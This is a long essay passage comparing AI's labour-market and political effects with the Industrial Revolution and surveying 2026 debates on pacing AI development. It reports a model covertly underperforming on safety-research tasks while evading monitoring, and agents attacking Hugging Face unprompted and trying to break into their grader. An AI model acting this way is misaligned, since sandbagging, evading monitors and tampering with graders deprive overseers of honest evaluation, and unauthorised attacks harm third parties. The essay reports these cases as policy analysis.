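The Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre, tracks changes in the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. Its reports have used an index equal to half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of workers. If clerks fall from 30 to 27 per cent of workers, nurses rise from 10 to 13 per cent and other shares stay the same, the index is 3, because 3 per cent of workers would have had to change occupations. The lab's first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had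 when computers and the internet arrived, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment.

The effect found in the payroll study would barely show in an index for the whole economy. Suppose three million people aged 22 to 25 would normally work in the most exposed occupations. If 19 per cent of those jobs were missing, that would be 570,000 jobs, or about a third of one per cent of American employment.

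Goldman Sachs counted only layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The true number could be higher or lower, because a company that is losing customers might prefer to tell investors that it is automating, while one that is automating might not want to tell its staff.

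Layoff counts miss jobs that employers never advertised. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. That would fit the payroll study, since people aged 22 to 25 depend most on new vacancies. The European evidence is less clear. At a conference, a speaker from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reported changes in hiring where employers have adopted AI most effectively, but attendees also heard that the data suggest young and mature workers have suffered about equally (The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026)).

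The American pattern is historically unusual. Among hand-loom weavers and telephone operators, those with years in the trade lost the most, while newcomers went into other work. So far AI seems to be making it harder for beginners to get hired without displacing experienced workers. If that lasts, insurance for people who lose long-held jobs would not cover many of those affected, and firms may later run short of experienced people because they trained too few.

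### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for relying on historical comparisons in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and because they expect its effects to take decades to spread through the economy. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

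"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society as organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits, and a better model removes only some of them. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades because engineers had to collect experience on real roads without killing people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Narayanan points out that forecasters still expect the number of radiologists to grow for decades, although nobody has found a skill in which they remain better than AI.

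The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On that view, the two decades of work on self-driving cars reflect how much data the software of the time needed, and future systems may need far less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The prediction has held so far, but the professionals' lead, which was 20 points in spring 2025, disappeared within about a year.

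Their view of employment is stronger, because they expect economic change to be gradual even if models improve quickly. A breakthrough in AI would therefore not refute the theory, but testing it will take years of evidence on how quickly workplaces change. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were describing advanced AI as transformative and planning regular tests of whether it can do AI research, while still expecting organisations to set the pace of social change.

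### The first Industrial Revolution as the closest precedent

In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) accept history as a guide but think most people look at the wrong period. In their account, the machines of 1750 to 1850 replaced human strength and dexterity. Later machines mostly improved on those, and early computers mainly helped people with their work. Today's developers aim to replace human thinking at work, so Schneider and Vipond conclude that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent of similar scale. A forecast based on the past fifty years would be like one made in 1750 by an economist who had excellent recent data but no way to foresee the coming changes.

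Schneider and Vipond divide history too neatly, since the dial telephone replaced people as directly as the power loom did. The argument about scale is more persuasive. Hand-spinning employed about 8 per cent of Britain's population before machines replaced it, and the same share of Americans today would be about 27 million people. AI has displaced far fewer workers so far, and Schneider and Vipond acknowledge that some researchers doubt it will ever do what its developers intend.

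Even if the mechanism and the scale match, institutions have changed. Weavers could not vote or bargain collectively, and their only safety net was poor relief. Workers in rich countries now have unemployment insurance, and those who lose their trade can vote against the government at the next election. These protections should make poverty like the weavers' less likely, but their strength depends on politics, and the US Congress has let its main scheme for displaced workers lapse.

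R Street looks for a different kind of precedent, in which ordinary life changed completely within one lifetime, and chooses the Black Death and the years from about 1865 to 1945. The plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of England's people. Parliament tried to freeze wages with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but wages rose anyway and serfdom gradually broke down. This is a good example of a government failing to hold back economic change by law, but it is a misleading guide to AI's effect on wages. The plague made workers scarce and therefore expensive, while a machine that can do their work in effect increases their supply.

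### If machines can do the new work too

In past transitions, new tasks eventually made up for much of the displacement because each machine could do only a few things, so people were still the best or cheapest choice for the new work. An automatic telephone switch could connect a call but not type a letter. A system that can do most kinds of thinking might take the new tasks as soon as they appear. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on a discussion forum, adds that people turned to mental work when machines took over physical labor, and that it is hard to see what they would turn to next.

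*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models this worry by dividing work into tasks of increasing complexity, with machines gradually becoming able to do more complex ones. Automation lowers wages by pushing people into the remaining tasks, while investment in more machines and buildings raises wages by making each remaining worker more valuable. In the model, wages can rise for ever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they can start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment.

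The collapse happens because an employer with a machine that can do any hour of an accountant's work for £2 will not pay a person more than £2 for that hour. Retraining the accountant helps only if the machine cannot do the new job as cheaply. If costs kept falling at anything like the recent rate, the £2 would soon be a few pence.

The radiologists are a good argument against expecting this soon, because a profession can outlast the automation of many of its tasks. Somebody must still take responsibility, talk to patients and deal with unusual cases, and the law may require a person. In a poll that Schneider and Vipond cite, 35 to 40 per cent of leading economists agreed that AI would raise long-term unemployment. An early sign that the old pattern was breaking would be a fall in hiring in the occupations that displaced workers now move into. American workers who recently retrained gained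 mainly by moving into occupations less exposed to AI, so the pattern still seemed to hold for them.

### Where no past technology is a guide

Some properties of AI have no counterpart in steam, electricity or the internet. An AI agent, a program that works towards a goal over many steps, chooses those steps itself, whereas a loom does nothing until somebody sets it up. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16 per cent when similar tasks were framed as making AI more capable. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions, and the company's monitoring mostly failed to detect this.

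The kind of inspection that made steamboats safer is less reliable for an AI model if the model behaves differently when a task merely looks different. A boiler that passed its annual pressure test would very probably hold on the river, but an inspector can't infer from a passed test that such a model will work as well in use.

AI also helps to build its successors. Earlier machines contributed to better machines too, as when steam pumps drained the mines that supplied coal for steam engines, but people did the inventing. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the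 agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers, such as the FrontierMath problems, than at tasks without them.

How much this matters depends on what AI cannot speed up. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months, nine for research and three for training and testing, and each generation doubles the speed of the next one's research. The first four generations then take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and 4.1 months, and later ones always take more than three. If each generation instead doubled the speed of everything, they would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them would fit into two years. The history of electricity does not show which case is more realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to apply in either case, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

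The last difference is that some mistakes with AI may be impossible to correct. Congress could tighten the steamboat law after the explosions, and refiners could take lead out of petrol, though neither step undid the harm already done. A society cannot correct an error that destroys it, and it may not be able to recall an AI model once people have copied it, which is why economists model extreme risks separately. The historical record cannot show how likely such an error is, because it was written only by societies that survived their technologies. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison than electricity in this respect, but governments keep them under guard, and they have no use in shops or hospitals.

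Narayanan, like Wildavsky, favours resilience, which he considers the best defence even against catastrophe. He adds that restricting AI to a few organisations would make any shock more sudden. He is probably right about many dangers, but resilience cannot be the only defence against a harm that might leave nobody able to recover.

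## Who has decided how fast a technology spreads?

In industrial Britain, the owners of the machines mostly decided how fast the technology spread, and Parliament and the army backed them. With AI, a handful of companies make most of these decisions, and governments have begun to intervene.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1817. In Nottinghamshire they smashed stocking frames, which knitters had used for more than two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, badly sewn stockings, hired people without an apprenticeship and cut pay. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked frames that were replacing them. In Lancashire crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

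The croppers had first tried the law, asking for enforcement of a sixteenth-century statute that banned the gig mill, a machine that did part of their work. Parliament suspended the ban in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. In February 1812 the government introduced a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to oppose it, arguing that poverty had driven the men to violence, but Parliament passed the bill within weeks. That summer the Commons passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, as the knitters had asked, but the Lords rejected it.

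According to Wooldridge's *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (2026), the Luddites broke more than a thousand machines, and the government deployed as many as 14,000 troops against them. At York in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The violence faded, and within a generation shearing frames had replaced the croppers.

### The Swing riots

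In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, many of them arson attacks. Rioters signed their threatening letters "Captain Swing", the name of an invented leader.

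Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified machines from farm advertisements and manufacturers' customer lists in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830, and from official surveys of farming, then mapped them across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent in those without.

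That comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, when few parishes had machines, heavy soil made no significant difference to unrest.

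By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That figure is too high to take literally, because the roughly 600 machines the study located would then have led to 3,900 riots, more than took place. The estimate is probably inflated because newspapers mentioned only a fraction of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. If newspapers recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine led to roughly 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

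Machines were less strongly linked to riots where labourers had other work nearby. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, because labourers there had lost the grazing that once fed a cow or a few sheep. Both results come from simpler comparisons without the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. In an LSE blog post, they conclude that modern societies should consider welfare and alternative jobs rather than slowing the adoption of technology.

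The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, the labourers got more of what they wanted than the Luddites had. In their 1969 history of the riots, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and considered the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas, though the published article does not include this among its conclusions. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that voters who lived near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831, which helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832.

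### Why Britain sided with the machines

Earlier rulers had often protected old trades. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for the stocking frame in 1589 because it would reduce her subjects to begging. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey attributes this to rulers' fear of unrest, and argues that countries stayed poor when people who stood to lose from machines could block them. By the late eighteenth century, British merchants and manufacturers had gained influence in Parliament. Rivalry with other countries also made falling behind look more dangerous than riots. After crowds attacked spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates resolved that destroying machines in Britain would only move them abroad.

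Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives more weight to ideas. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) he argues that much of the British elite had come to believe that useful knowledge would improve life, and that the state should not protect one trade at everybody else's expense. He also thinks that established interests eventually suppress invention in any single country, and that competition between countries keeps it going somewhere.

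Both explanations are plausible, but neither is a reason to think that Parliament weighed the weavers' losses against the nation's gains. It had little need to, because most of the people who lost out could not vote.

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar who taught at Harvard, collected cases from coffee to genetically modified crops in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He concluded that people resist a technology more because they expect to lose by it than because it is new, and that they resist most when they think a few people will gain and many will bear the risk. In some of his cases, the objectors won. American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and the tax lasted until 1950. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records until the record companies agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians for free concerts. Dairy farmers had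 votes and musicians could withhold something the record companies needed, but the croppers, English cloth finishers whose work was mechanized in the early 1800s, had neither advantage.

### Who sets the pace of AI

An American AI company decides for itself when to train a stronger model, when to sell it and whether to use it to build the next one. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It wants the time to make its next model harder to steal and to improve its alignment (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend). No security incident prompted the training delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic has also paused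 the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its software for detecting misuse improves. Customers and rivals had no say in either decision, and the company could reverse both.

Governments have been less consistent. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, in which companies may give the government access up to 30 days before release. The trade site PPC Land calls this change a full circle. The White House presented the new order partly as a way of cutting regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had hastily taken apart, O'Brien (2026) reported for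 the Associated Press.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the review, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A licence with published conditions would at least let companies know what they had to prove and let outsiders judge whether the conditions made sense.

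The withdrawal does show that a government can recall a model as long as it runs only on its maker's computers.

In late September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

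The European Union delayed some of its AI rules instead of slowing the technology. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them mainly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need to comply. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans AI apps that create fake nude images. Lawmakers therefore acted faster on a narrow harm that nearly everyone recognised than on broad duties that were not yet fully defined.

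### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at greater length for slowing gains in capability without halting training (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet.

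He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of safety work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
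2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The AI Futures Project had already published more specific rules. The table shows the four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), with their example figures.

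| Option | Example | What an auditor must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That nobody is training or improving a model |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies publish | How each company divides its chips |
| Limit on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models researchers use |
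| Risk ceiling | Less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company each month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The risk ceiling comes closest to what society cares about, but a limit of 1 per cent a month is less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at that limit would run an 11 per cent risk over a year, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30 per cent if their risks were independent. The ceiling is also the hardest rule to enforce, because assessors can count chips but could disagree widely about the risk. Gan's model, described earlier, compares rules of these kinds.

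In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader pacing rule (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The government could block a dangerous model even if the company wanted to use it only internally, and states could pass stricter laws. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days.

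Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these measures would slow AI development. The results suggest that a delay that looks large to a company can make little difference to the world. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its other research continues. A 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median results from the group's own model, with a wide range around each.

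Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments make such an agreement and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects great benefits from it.

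Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the ban would reach existing systems. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's speed limit addresses a similar danger, so the two camps now disagree more about whether to slow or ban such AI than about what is dangerous.

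### Objections to slowing down

Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei's first essay, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Garekar (2026), *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump and his allies see AI as a contest with China and dismiss safety warnings as overblown or self-serving, while Congress is too divided to act. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they build, but also to stay ahead of China (Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

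The argument about China resembles the Lancashire magistrates' resolution of 1779, and its strength depends on the length of the delay. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and, according to Gan, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The United States would therefore lose its lead if it alone paused for several years, but a 14-day wait would use up only a small part of it. A wait of 60 to 90 days falls in between, since Lifland's higher estimate of five months would use up a four-month lead.

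This arithmetic assumes that China's pace would not change. Lifland and colleagues argue that China would slow too, because its companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. This effect would last only while China is behind. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes think both sides of the American debate want to contain China, which suggests that Beijing may not see a slowdown as goodwill. The two governments have, however, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

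Others object to who is asking for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. He does not want the industry to police itself. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) says that the word "frontier" works like a moat, since a rule that slows everybody protects whoever is ahead.

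These critics have a fair point about incentives, and large companies can afford tests and evaluators more easily than newcomers can. But Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency block his own company's models, which is hard to explain as self-interest alone. The objection applies better to the voluntary measures, because a company can loosen limits it sets for itself.

### Waymo on the freeway

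Governments have more practice at controlling the pace of self-driving cars. California issues separate permits for testing a car with a person at the wheel, testing it with nobody in the driver's seat, and offering it to the public. A company has to qualify for each permit, and the state can withdraw it. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

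On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

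Waymo's own figures are a strong argument against taking its cars off the road. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). If that record also held on freeways, a ban that sent passengers back to human drivers would lead to 100 injury crashes for every 18 that Waymo's cars would have had.

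But the record may not hold on freeways. Waymo opened them to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles were probably on city streets. An average over past miles is also a poor guide to a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a mistake such as ignoring a road closure may recur across the fleet, whereas a human driver's mistake is limited to one car. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of them without a fix.

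The freeway ban was a reasonable response to that uncertainty because it was narrow. Passengers kept most of the benefit, Waymo kept collecting evidence in the city, and the state can lift the ban once the company has fixed the fault. Staged permission works less well for a general-purpose model because officials can't restrict it by place. The nearest equivalent is to limit who may use its riskiest abilities.

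### What the public wants

Wooldridge cites one poll in which 66 per cent of American voters feared AI, and another in which 40 per cent of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28 per cent two years earlier. He doesn't name the pollsters, so the figures are better evidence of general worry than of its precise level. The fear of losing a job also goes well beyond the evidence so far, which shows little effect on unemployment.

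In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question did not include possible downsides of delay, such as a later cure for a disease or a Chinese lead, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had.

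People also feel that others are deciding for them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55 per cent of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Wooldridge thinks this loss of control angers people more than lost jobs or the wealth of technology companies' owners do, and compares it with the weavers' complaint that they were losing control of their lives.

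Americans have some say over where companies build data centres, because local governments usually have to approve the land use. Local opponents blocked or stalled 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Wooldridge. Some of them may care more about water, noise and electricity bills than about AI. A planning meeting is a poor place to decide how fast AI should develop, but local officials are among the few decision-makers residents can vote out.
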